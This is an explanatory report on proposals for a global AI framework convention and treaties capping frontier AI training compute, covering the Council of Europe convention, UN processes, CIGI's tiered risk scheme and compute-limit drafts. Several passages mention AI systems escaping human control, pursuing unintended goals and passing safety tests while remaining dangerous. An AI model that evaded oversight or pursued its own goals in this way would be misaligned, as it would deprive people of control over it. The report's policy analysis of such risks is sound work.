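# Regularly Updated Global AI Standards Under a Framework Convention: Hardware, Trade, Labour and Open-Source AI

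## What a framework convention is and where talks on an AI treaty stand

A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims, general duties and institutions, and leaves detailed rules to later instruments. Governments have used this form for the ozone layer, climate change and tobacco control, where they agreed that a problem existed well before they could agree on what each country had to do about it. Under a framework convention on artificial intelligence, states would settle principles and procedures once, in a treaty open to every country, and then issue specific standards on a regular cycle. These standards could cover chips and computing power, trade in AI products and services, the effects of AI on workers, or open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Here, a standard means any specific rule or technical requirement that the treaty's members adopt, binding or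 not, unlike an industry standard, which is a voluntary technical specification from a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

No such global treaty exists. The Council of Europe, a regional human rights organisation, has produced a framework convention on AI, but too few signatories have ratified it for it to take effect. Governments have a forum to discuss AI at the United Nations, and since September 2026 several leaders have publicly asked for more than a forum, but treaty negotiations have not begun.

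### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Negotiators first adopt a text, which fixes its wording but binds nobody. States then sign it. Most large treaties also require ratification, the formal act by which a state accepts the treaty's duties as law, usually after its parliament has agreed. Signing such a treaty shows support and obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but the state does not yet have to carry out the duties in it. The treaty enters into force, or takes effect, once it has the number of ratifications set in its final clauses, and then only for those that have ratified it, which are called its parties. A party is normally a state, though a body such as the European Union can be one too.

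Countries and organisations often ratify a treaty long after signing it. The EU signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on 5 September 2024. The European Parliament then had to consent, and did so by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), twenty months after signing it.

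Unlike a treaty, a political declaration creates no legal duty, however firm its wording. Leaders sign it without a vote in parliament. The joint statements on frontier AI that leaders signed in autumn 2026 are declarations of this kind.

### The parts of a framework convention

The main text of a framework convention states an aim and general duties, typically to co-operate in research, exchange information and take suitable measures at home. It also sets up a Conference of the Parties, where the parties meet regularly to review progress and take decisions, and a secretariat, whose small permanent staff prepares those meetings and collects national reports.

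Protocols and annexes add detail to a framework convention. A protocol is a later treaty under the convention that states sign and ratify separately, and it binds only the states that join it. An annex is a technical part of a convention or protocol, such as a list of controlled substances. The parties can often change it by a quicker procedure than the main text requires.

The ozone treaties are the standard example. In the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (1985), states promised to take appropriate measures against harm to the ozone layer and to co-operate on research and monitoring, but they accepted no limit on any chemical. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 then limited two groups of gases that were destroying the ozone. It set dates for freezing and then cutting the production and use of listed chlorofluorocarbons, and a date for freezing the production and use of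 listed halons. A state had to join the convention before it could join the protocol. However, negotiators adopted the protocol and its detailed rules a year before the convention entered into force in 1988.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The closest thing to a framework convention on AI comes from the Council of Europe, which has 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Its Committee of Ministers adopted a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law in May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius that September. *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Rotenberg, 2025) reprints the full text with a short commentary. Rotenberg helped draft the convention and heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a network of AI policy experts and human rights advocates. States outside Europe may sign the convention if they helped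 negotiate it, and others may accede by invitation once it is in force.

Its general duties cover an AI system's whole life, from design to retirement. Each party must have measures to protect human rights and democratic processes, to ensure transparency, accountability, equality and privacy, and to give people remedies when an AI system violates their rights. If a system significantly affects someone's rights, that person must have enough information to contest the decision and a way to complain to an authority. Parties must also keep a framework for identifying and reducing risks, including testing before first use "where appropriate". They must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Each party needs an independent oversight body and must report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining.

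Nearly all of these duties require a party to "adopt or maintain measures" towards some end, in a manner that suits its own legal system. The convention contains no numerical threshold, no named test and no technical annex. It has no rules on chips, trade or open-weight models, and employment appears only in the preamble, as a wider impact that parties should consider. The Conference of the Parties meets "whenever necessary" instead of on a fixed timetable. It can make recommendations and discuss additions to the treaty, but it cannot adopt binding standards on its own, and an amendment needs every party's acceptance. The convention therefore sets general duties, as the framework model intends, but has few of the procedures needed to produce detailed rules at regular intervals.

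The convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. It also does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

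The convention binds private companies less strictly than public authorities. Parties must apply it to public bodies and to firms acting for them. For all other private activity, a party must declare when it signs or ratifies whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures" that serve the same purpose. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records three such declarations. Norway will apply the obligations to private actors. The EU will do so through its own AI Act, the regulation it passed in 2024. The clause leaves enough room that Ukraine could choose other measures without specifying them, so companies there cannot tell from its declaration what they will have to do.

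As of late October 2026, the database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. (Rotenberg's higher figure of 37 for January 2025 includes each EU member state separately.) Signatories include Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay, but not China. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of which must be Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members. Even if all four arrived in December 2026, the convention could not take effect before April 2027.

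### Why it has no specific duty for general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can each be used for many tasks in many products. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are the main subject of leaders' 2026 calls for a treaty. The Council of Europe's convention does not mention them and contains no explanation for the omission.

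The most likely explanation is that the convention regulates AI by its use. Its definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce an output, so the same provisions cover a frontier model and a program that scores benefit claims. Parties must consider a system's "context and intended use" when they manage risk, which works for a hiring tool with one intended use but badly for a model with thousands. The research exemption also excludes much of the period when a developer trains and tests a model, which is when its dangerous abilities first appear.

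*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes the alternative, which is to govern a class of models by their capabilities. It traces general-purpose AI as a legal category to the EU's AI Act. Timing explains at most part of the category's absence from the Council of Europe's convention. The EU completed the act in June 2024, a month after the Council of Europe adopted the convention, but EU negotiators had reached political agreement on the act, including its rules for general-purpose models, in December 2023, so the convention's drafters could have known of the category.

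A party remains free to regulate these models at home. The EU does so in the AI Act, which it will also use to carry out the convention. A state without such rules can ratify the convention without adding any, and many states have none. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. The convention's preamble mentions possible "further instruments" on specific issues, which could include a protocol on general-purpose models.

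### The United Nations track

The Council of Europe built its convention on human rights, a starting point that governments worldwide share to differing degrees, as the UN process has shown. General Assembly Resolution 79/325, which states adopted by consensus in August 2025, created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and report each year on the evidence about AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Under the resolution, the Panel is meant to inform policy, not prescribe it, so it sets no standards. The Dialogue is an annual meeting of governments and other interested groups, where the Panel presents its findings.

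The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. EJIL:Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), in which three legal scholars analyse the official statements, describes a split over references to human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in its statement, and neither Japan nor Türkiye referred to human rights. The recurring theme was access to AI technology and the capacity to govern it. If this reading is fair, a global convention would need a different focus from the European one, and poorer countries would expect it to deliver more than restrictions.

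The Dialogue's two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The next co-chairs are expected to work towards common understandings on priority areas, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) by the Center on International Cooperation, a research institute at New York University. The Center also notes that, as in any universal process, including every country gives the forum its legitimacy but makes agreement on substance harder.

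### September to November 2026

During the General Assembly's high-level week that September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

On 21 September, Finland and Norway published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). At publication it had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. They want companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments to co-ordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN member states only to "explore creating an international institution" able to set standards, enable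 verification and bring states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

Press coverage presented this as a demand for binding international oversight, but the text does not contain the words "binding", "treaty" or "convention". The closest provision is mandatory testing, which is listed under what companies should do. The text does not specify who would make it mandatory.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September that states should explore all options, including "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026). He thought it was too late to call for a halt to AI development because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake, and argued instead for shared rules and testing before deployment. He also said that the world might need an institution to set common technical standards for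 AI, and cited the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency as models. Garekar's article is titled *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, but Balakrishnan only asked states to explore the idea, and the article reports no draft, list of topics or timetable. In the same week as the speech, President Erdogan of Türkiye called for a common international legal framework.

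On 9 November the leaders of nine states and the heads of nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. The states included Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and the companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with technical standards that keep pace with the models' abilities, and to sharing information about serious incidents. These commitments are close to what a treaty standard might one day require, but the text is a declaration, not a treaty, and its standards are those that national authorities set or recognise.

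Two weeks later, Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called there on 23 November for states to develop "a globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, lists the starting points he suggested: shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight. Such a framework could be a treaty, a General Assembly resolution or a set of voluntary principles, and Guterres did not specify which in the reported remarks. The summit's Call to Action, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes it, dealt mainly with investment in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants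 also proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, to give every country some basic computing power.

AFP's report called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. That is a journalist's judgement, but it has some support because neither country signed the Paris Declaration, or the Finnish and Norwegian appeal at its launch. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention in September 2024, under the previous administration, but has not ratified it.

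As of early December 2026, no UN body has adopted a mandate to negotiate an AI treaty. Such a mandate would normally be a General Assembly resolution that sets up a negotiating committee and defines its task. The Assembly passed one for climate change in December 1990, and negotiators adopted the framework convention about seventeen months later, in May 1992. The UN convention on cybercrime took five years from mandate to adoption. Guterres's one-year target would therefore be quick for a treaty even if talks opened at once, and he was asking states "to begin discussions", according to the UN's own account, carried by allAfrica (2026). He leaves office at the end of December. The second Global Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

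## The case for a framework convention with standards issued on a regular cycle

The argument for a framework convention is that AI changes quickly, while full treaties take years to negotiate and ratify and are hard to amend afterwards. States should therefore agree once on who meets, who gives scientific advice, who decides and by what majority. The institutions they set up can then update the detailed standards as often as the technology requires.

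A framework convention is appealing largely because states would not have to start over with each new problem. Separate treaties each need their own mandate, negotiating committee and round of ratifications, while a convention already has its conference, staff and member countries in place when a problem appears. A government with doubts about the current rules can also join knowing that they will be reviewed.

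### A fast technology and slow treaties

Few people dispute that AI outpaces international rule-making. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's trade and development body, notes that Twitter took about two years to reach its first million users, while ChatGPT reached 100 million in two months. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) contrasts multilateral negotiations, which take years, with AI's "monthly or even weekly iteration cycles".

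Models and the tests for them change within months, but a large data centre takes far longer to plan and build, and a duty to report serious accidents could stand unchanged for decades. The speed of AI is therefore a good reason to update technical details often, but a weaker reason to update general duties. It is not a reason to put chips, trade, labour and open-weight models on the same timetable.

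The record on treaties mostly supports the argument. The UN cybercrime convention and the Council of Europe's AI convention have both moved slowly, and amending a treaty is often no easier. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas of the Institute for Law & AI, warns that a single detailed treaty could lock in the rules on AI for decades, because states have found multilateral treaties so difficult to amend. The paper links this to the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to steer when it is new, but its effects are then hardest to foresee.

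Negotiators finished the climate convention quickly, partly because they left the hardest question, how much each country must cut emissions, for later. A framework convention can be quick for the same reason, but later negotiations may take up the time saved.

### One treaty or several

States could instead write several separate treaties, each detailed and limited to one problem. Villalobos and Maas call this the piecemeal approach, in which states regulate one part of a larger problem as it stands when they negotiate, and create no process for further agreements. Treaties on weapons of mass destruction generally follow this pattern, and tend to have more specific duties and stronger enforcement than framework conventions.

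The main argument against piecemeal treaties is political. Villalobos and Maas expect at most one or two such treaties if present trends continue. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety, with duties light enough to protect their lead. A group of developing countries, perhaps led by China, might respond with a treaty that stresses sharing benefits and controlling risks more strictly. A framework convention could include both groups by starting with general duties that address each group's concerns. It also commits states to keep negotiating with the same partners, so no member has to fear that the others will settle later questions without it.

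Many countries have reason to object to their exclusion from international AI governance. In 2024, the UN's AI advisory body counted 118 countries that had joined none of seven major international AI initiatives, a figure UNCTAD repeats. UNCTAD expects their absence to affect both the legitimacy and the content of the rules, which may overlook, for example, poor working conditions in AI hardware manufacturing or the effects of AI data work on vulnerable regions. The UN's Global Dialogue has since given most countries a place in a discussion, but not in a body that sets rules.

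A wide scope also has drawbacks. General duties set a minimum that ambitious governments can exceed, but others may do only the minimum and postpone the rest. States may join different protocols, with different reservations, which would split the single regime up again. A treaty with fixed limits on frontier AI would avoid some of these problems by covering less.

### The CIGI proposal

The fullest outline of a global convention comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose a treaty whose aim would be "beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI for all humanity. It would set shared principles and create a Conference of the Parties. States would then negotiate protocols one at a time, starting with the most urgent. The authors list nine possible topics,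 in three groups:

- **Sharing benefits:** access to safe AI tools and skills; the use of AI for global public goods, such as vaccines; and a fair distribution of the productivity gains.
- **Reducing risks:** public safety; concentration of power over AI; highly persuasive AI and freedom of thought; and military use.
- **Making decisions:** legitimate decisions about future AI development; and worldwide reflection on sentient AI and on AI that matches people at most or all mental tasks.

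They would begin with two threats to public safety: the use of AI as a weapon and the loss of human control over it. They would start there because the harm could be catastrophic and come within a few years, and because every society has an interest in avoiding it, which should make agreement easier. Work on the other topics could go on at the same time.

The safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers by their risk to global public safety.

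| Tier | Assessed risk | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negligible | No common restrictions. Countries may still regulate at home, and shared liability rules may apply. |
| 2 | Manageable | Everyone who develops or uses the system needs a licence. National authorities can issue it, but under common global standards, which could include outside safety evaluations and strong security against theft of the model. |
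| 3 | Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may develop or run the system. |
| 4 | Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until better safety methods bring the risk down. |

Five bodies would run the scheme. A council of governments would set the risk thresholds, and a scientific commission would assess which kinds of model fall into each tier and update those assessments. An agency would write the licensing standards and monitor compliance. Only a joint laboratory would be allowed to train systems above the limit for licensed development, and an adjudicator would settle disputes.

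This division of labour is the proposal's best way to keep up with AI. How much risk to accept is a political question, and the decision can stand for years. Cass-Beggs and colleagues compare it with nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage to stay below one in 10,000 a year. The commission handles the scientific question of which models exceed the limit, and it can revise its answer without a new treaty. It can move a type of model down a tier if safety research advances, or up if a new ability appears.

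The risk is hard to measure. Engineers can estimate the chance of core damage in a nuclear reactor from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but there is no comparable method for estimating the chance that a model causes a catastrophe. The proposal described methods for assessing AI risk as still in their infancy in 2024, and the Paris Declaration of November 2026 treats a common evaluation framework as something its signatories have yet to build. Under the proposal, regulators would act on the most cautious reasonable estimates where scientists disagree. If they disagree widely, that rule could push many models into the upper tiers, and governments would then fight over the commission's assessments as hard as they would have fought over the treaty.

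Licensing also needs a narrower definition. Read literally, the second tier would require everyone who uses a chatbot assessed as a manageable risk to have a licence.

### Where the four areas fit in the CIGI proposal

Cass-Beggs and colleagues call their nine topics illustrative and accept that some may suit separate agreements better. None directly matches hardware, trade, labour or open-weight models, though three of these four areas appear in some form.

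**Hardware** features most prominently in the proposal, under public safety. The agency would set licensing standards for compute providers, and states would have to allow monitoring of AI facilities on their territory. If AI advanced quickly without a reliable way to control it, the scheme would also have to keep computing power from anyone outside it. That would amount to a collective export control, a much larger step than a technical standard. The proposal has no requirements for chip design. According to the proposal, many of the technologies needed to detect how people use computing power require further research.

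Open-weight models also come under public safety, mainly as a danger. Even the milder of the paper's two scenarios, in which AI advances slowly and safety methods improve, includes common rules against the open release of models that could cause widespread harm. The second tier's security requirement also conflicts with open release, since a developer cannot both protect a model's weights from theft and publish them. A protocol on access could favour open release as a cheap way to spread AI tools, but the paper does not discuss how it would fit with the safety protocol.

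Job loss, the main **labour** issue in the proposal, appears on a chart of risks but has no protocol. The nearest topic is the distribution of productivity gains. The proposal mentions taxes, income transfers and a "windfall clause", a promise by AI companies to donate profits above a very high level. These measures would compensate people after AI had changed the economy, but would not regulate how employers use AI or the conditions of the people who label its training data.

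The proposal has no protocol for trade. Its council could apply sanctions, which might restrict trade, but the proposal has no rules on tariffs, market access or whether countries recognise each other's safety tests. A convention with standards in all four areas would need at least one more protocol, for trade, and a real protocol for labour. Its drafters would also have to decide whether open-weight models belong under safety, access or both.

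### Two designs centred on the United Nations

Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, fill part of the gap on trade. They propose a "Global AI Governance Roadmap": one framework instrument with six annexes under the headings of risks, rewards and rules. The annexes would contain:

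- a common framework for evaluating frontier models;
- a declaration on AI and the integrity of public information;
- a framework for access to computing power, data and skills;
- guidelines for governments' own use of AI;
- a mechanism to help different national rules work together;
- a paper with options for organising the institutions.

The mechanism for national rules would set minimum requirements for documents and disclosure, and supply templates for mutual recognition, in which countries accept each other's tests or certificates. It would lower costs for companies that sell AI across borders. The authors treat computing power as something to share, through regional centres and a voluntary fund, whereas CIGI treats it mainly as something to license. They say little about open-weight models except that these models widen access, and none of the annexes covers labour.

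The Roadmap's timetable is short, at 24 months: six for consultation, twelve for expert work and six to turn the results into a negotiated text for the General Assembly. However, it relies on the Global Dialogue, which the Roadmap describes as "a non-negotiating format", and the UN gave the Dialogue no new money from its regular budget. The annexes in the Roadmap's minimum version would be "frameworks rather than binding obligations", so they would not be annexes in the usual treaty sense. The first Dialogue produced a summary by its co-chairs, not the hoped-for outline of a negotiated instrument. The Roadmap is best understood as a possible agenda for a convention, and it is realistic because it requires so little of governments at the start.

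The World Internet Conference's programme goes further. The organisation is based in Beijing, and the report's co-leads are Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Most of the contributors come from Chinese companies and institutes, including Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. The report proposes a platform with a mandate from the General Assembly and the power to co-ordinate, set standards and, where necessary, oversee their use. States' duties would grow gradually through international conventions. The report covers hardware and open-source AI together by calling for international rules on "critical resources" (computing power, chips, data and open-source algorithms), with the stated purpose of reducing misuse at its source and making access fairer. On trade, it proposes that major economies recognise each other's safety tests in high-risk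 uses. It mentions labour only when it lists changes in employment as a risk.

The report also criticises export controls and "technological blockades", which conflicts with CIGI's stricter scenario, where members would have to deny computing power to outsiders. Both sides could support a convention with a chapter on compute and still expect opposite hardware standards from it.

### Agreeing on the institutions once

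The argument assumes that states will find it easier to agree on institutions than on rules, but a recent vote suggests otherwise. On 25 November 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The EU and the United States had objected to the text, which would confirm the UN as a place for governments to discuss civilian AI. Fifteen months earlier, states had created the UN's AI panel and Dialogue by consensus.

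The EU is open to international rules on AI. It has ratified the Council of Europe's convention, and the European Commission signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. The dispute seems to be about how large a part the UN should play, a question that states would have to settle first. The choice of institution determines who will have power over later rules, so governments have reason to bargain over it as hard as over the rules themselves.

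The designers of these proposals appear to know this, because they put off most of the institutional questions. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest that, to speed agreement, the convention might create little more than a Conference of the Parties and leave other bodies to the protocols. The council, commission and agency they propose for keeping the standards current would then be created only with the safety protocol. Camelli and de Mooij leave the choice between a council, a co-ordinating group and an observatory to their sixth annex. The World Internet Conference recommends that states "further explore" a platform. In practice, states would agree once on a meeting and a process but still have to negotiate the bodies that do the technical work.

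CIGI suggests that a core group of countries could adopt the safety protocol first and extend it to all countries later. That would avoid a worldwide vote on its institutions, but the protocol would do little about frontier AI unless the group included the countries where companies build it.

### Renewing the detail

The regular cycle is the least developed part of the case, because none of the three proposals discussed here sets an interval between updates. CIGI's commission would update its risk assessments "on an ongoing basis", and its council could amend the protocol and change the tiers. Villalobos and Maas would let the Conference of the Parties refine duties over time. Camelli and de Mooij mention a "light successor mechanism" to carry on the work, but their 24-month schedule covers only writing the instrument.

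The World Internet Conference comes closest, calling for "regular, periodic review" of AI safety standards. It assigns these reviews to existing international standards organisations, whose industry standards are voluntary, while states' binding duties would come from conventions. Its report does not explain how a revised industry standard would become a binding duty. Without such a link, the frequent updates would apply only to voluntary standards, while the binding conventions would change slowly.

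Treaty lawyers can connect a framework convention to regularly updated standards through mechanisms such as annexes that change automatically unless enough parties object. The case for this approach depends more on whether such mechanisms can keep pace with AI than on which topics the protocols cover.

Frequent renewal would also strain governments with few experts, a problem its supporters rarely discuss. Camelli and de Mooij warn that many countries' UN missions could not handle a heavy load of negotiation for the first Dialogue alone. A new round of standards every year or two, in four technical fields, would favour governments with large expert staffs and companies that can afford to follow every meeting. The treaty's routine work could then lack the inclusion that justifies making the treaty universal.

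### Conventions that stay empty, and the hybrid reply

A more basic objection is that many framework conventions never acquire the detail they were meant to have, or acquire it too late. Villalobos and Maas, who favour the model, give evidence against it by comparing the dates on which five later agreements and their parent conventions entered into force.

| Convention | Later agreement | Years between entry into force |
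|---|---|---|
| Climate change (1994) | Kyoto Protocol (2005) | 11 |
| Climate change (1994) | Paris Agreement (2016) | 22 |
| Biological diversity (1993) | Cartagena Protocol (2003) | 10 |
| Biological diversity (1993) | Nagoya Protocol (2014) | 21 |
| Ozone layer (1988) | Montreal Protocol (1989) | Less than 1 |

The ozone treaties, which supporters of framework conventions like to cite, are the exception in this group. Their negotiators could start with a short list of chemicals, whereas AI has no such list. The legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, whose work Villalobos and Maas use, offers another reason for delay. States tend to choose a framework convention when they cannot agree on specifics, so they still disagree when they negotiate the protocols.

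The delay can itself do harm. Some states may ratify the general treaty and then refuse the protocols that would give it content. The treaty may also create an illusion of regulation and draw attention away from better solutions. Political scientists call such bodies "empty institutions". The Council of Europe's AI convention already shows part of the problem. Schwab and colleagues found that eight of the twenty jurisdictions they studied had negotiated or signed it, and that this had given none of them a duty aimed at general-purpose models.

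Villalobos and Maas reply with a hybrid design. The convention would contain detailed duties from the first day on any matter where states already agree, and general duties with later protocols on the rest. They point to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which set detailed rules for moving waste across borders and left liability for damage to a later protocol. Their design has four main features:

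- **Red lines in the main text.** States would ban certain dangerous kinds of AI at once.
- **Verification from the start.** An existing or new body would check compliance immediately. If states refused a full system, the convention would create a basic one that the Conference of the Parties could strengthen without a protocol.
- **A list of protocols to negotiate,** perhaps with deadlines. The list would stay open, so that states could add new problems.
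- **Economic incentives.** Members could make access to their markets depend on compliance with international standards, or reserve some benefits of AI for countries that keep to the treaty, much as the nuclear non-proliferation regime links peaceful nuclear technology to safeguards.

The last two features respond most directly to the record in the table. A deadline gives the Conference of the Parties an agenda and makes delay visible, although it does not oblige the parties to agree. Market access gives reluctant states a reason to accept the result, provided the states with the largest markets join the treaty. Assigning verification to a body that the conference can strengthen would avoid the long wait for a protocol.

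The red lines are harder to defend. The paper's examples from 2024 include a ban on highly advanced systems that could plan far ahead, might pursue goals their developers did not intend, or would be easy to misuse widely. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so a ban in those words might cover products in daily use. There was also less agreement behind the ban than there appeared to be, because the General Assembly resolutions that the paper cites endorse AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", a phrase that governments can support without agreeing on any prohibition.

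By late 2026 there was more agreement on sharing information about serious incidents. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal and the Paris Declaration call for governments to do so. Guterres asked for openness about near misses as well at the Bridgetown summit, according to Xinhua. The World Internet Conference's report, whose contributors are mostly Chinese, recommends that developers and others disclose safety incidents and share information about them. None of this binds the United States or China, but a duty to report incidents is specific, needs little revision and threatens no country's position in the AI race.

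A hybrid convention negotiated now could probably include that duty, and perhaps a general requirement to test frontier models before release. Standards on chips, trade, labour and open-weight models would almost certainly have to come later, in protocols. That second stage took a decade or more in the climate and biodiversity treaties.

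## The case for a separate treaty with fixed limits on frontier AI

Some researchers want states to agree now on a treaty that limits the training of frontier models, and to leave trade, labour and benefit-sharing to other agreements. They fear that a framework convention's first protocol would come too late to prevent harm from the most dangerous AI, or that governments would settle for general duties and never agree on a limit.

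Most of these proposals sort models by training compute, the number of calculations used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and that compute requires chips, which governments can count. The EU's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models to which it applies extra rules.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

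Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and drew from them a "conditional" treaty. Developers could go on building very large models for as long as public auditors found the risk acceptable. The procedure has four steps:

1. **Threshold.** AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in countries such as the United Kingdom and Japan, set a compute threshold and revise it over time. The proposal does not suggest a number.
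2. **Audits.** Above the threshold, public evaluators test the model at intervals during its development, with access to some or all of its inner workings. Other auditors, who could be accredited private firms, check the developer's security, risk management and safety culture.
3. **Judgement.** The institutes decide whether the model poses an unacceptable risk through loss of human control, other malfunctions or malicious use. They may ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays below a set level.
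4. **Pause.** If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, the treaty's parties must make sure that development stops.

The institutes can therefore halt development only indirectly. Their finding triggers the pause, but a government has to enforce it, perhaps against its own leading company or, since the treaty would ideally cover military models too, its own army. Scholefield and colleagues consider the United States and China essential members but propose no rule for cases in which the American and Chinese evaluators disagree.

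The audits are also weaker than the procedure suggests. The UK's institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, a researcher whom the review cites, argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that passing does not prove a model is dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. The institutes would therefore rarely have conclusive grounds for a halt. The treaty also leaves them to define "unacceptable", so governments could end up arguing about each model.

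### A ban with a number

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty fixes a procedure rather than a limit. The fullest draft treaty with a fixed limit is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, which argues that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Their draft sorts new training runs into three bands.

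| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run in advance |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from specific exceptions such as medical technology |

The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them heavily. The draft would also ban research that makes general AI more capable, because better methods would let developers do more with the compute still allowed.

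A numerical limit is harder to weaken than a duty to take "appropriate measures". Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, as an example of a cap that prevents disputes over wording. However, supporters of a cap on AI disagree on the number. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, and only four specify a level above which training would be banned. Those levels range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Scher and colleagues call their own figures guesses and accept that nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous.

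### What the limits are for, and how they end

Before a government agrees to a cap, it will want to know how it can get out of it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines this question for a compute cap signed by China and the members of NATO. Finke distinguishes between relaxation (raising the cap for everyone), termination (ending the agreement) and withdrawal (one state leaving).

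When it is safe to relax the cap depends on what the cap is for. Finke names three dangers that the conditions must address, and sketches the kind of evidence that could count for each:

- **Rogue AI:** researchers build a capable model whose outputs they can fully explain, or prove that it meets safety requirements.
- **Catastrophic misuse:** well-paid testers try for a set time to get harmful output from a capable model, and fail.
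- **Catastrophic social change, such as mass unemployment:** each government submits a plan for coping with advanced AI.

Finke proposes a single procedure that would have to cover all three dangers, rather than a separate exit clause for each. Finke does not endorse any of the individual tests and considers none of them sufficient alone. To choose the procedure, Finke graded seven types of condition on how accurately they track the risk, how easily states can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and how much precedent they have. Five of the seven show the trade-offs.

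| Condition for loosening or leaving | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

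Only progress in preparedness, which includes safety research and society's ability to absorb shocks, scores high on accuracy, but nobody yet knows how to define it. Finke therefore recommends that the cap run for five years while a new organisation drafts the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions by then, they may extend the cap for two years or let it end.

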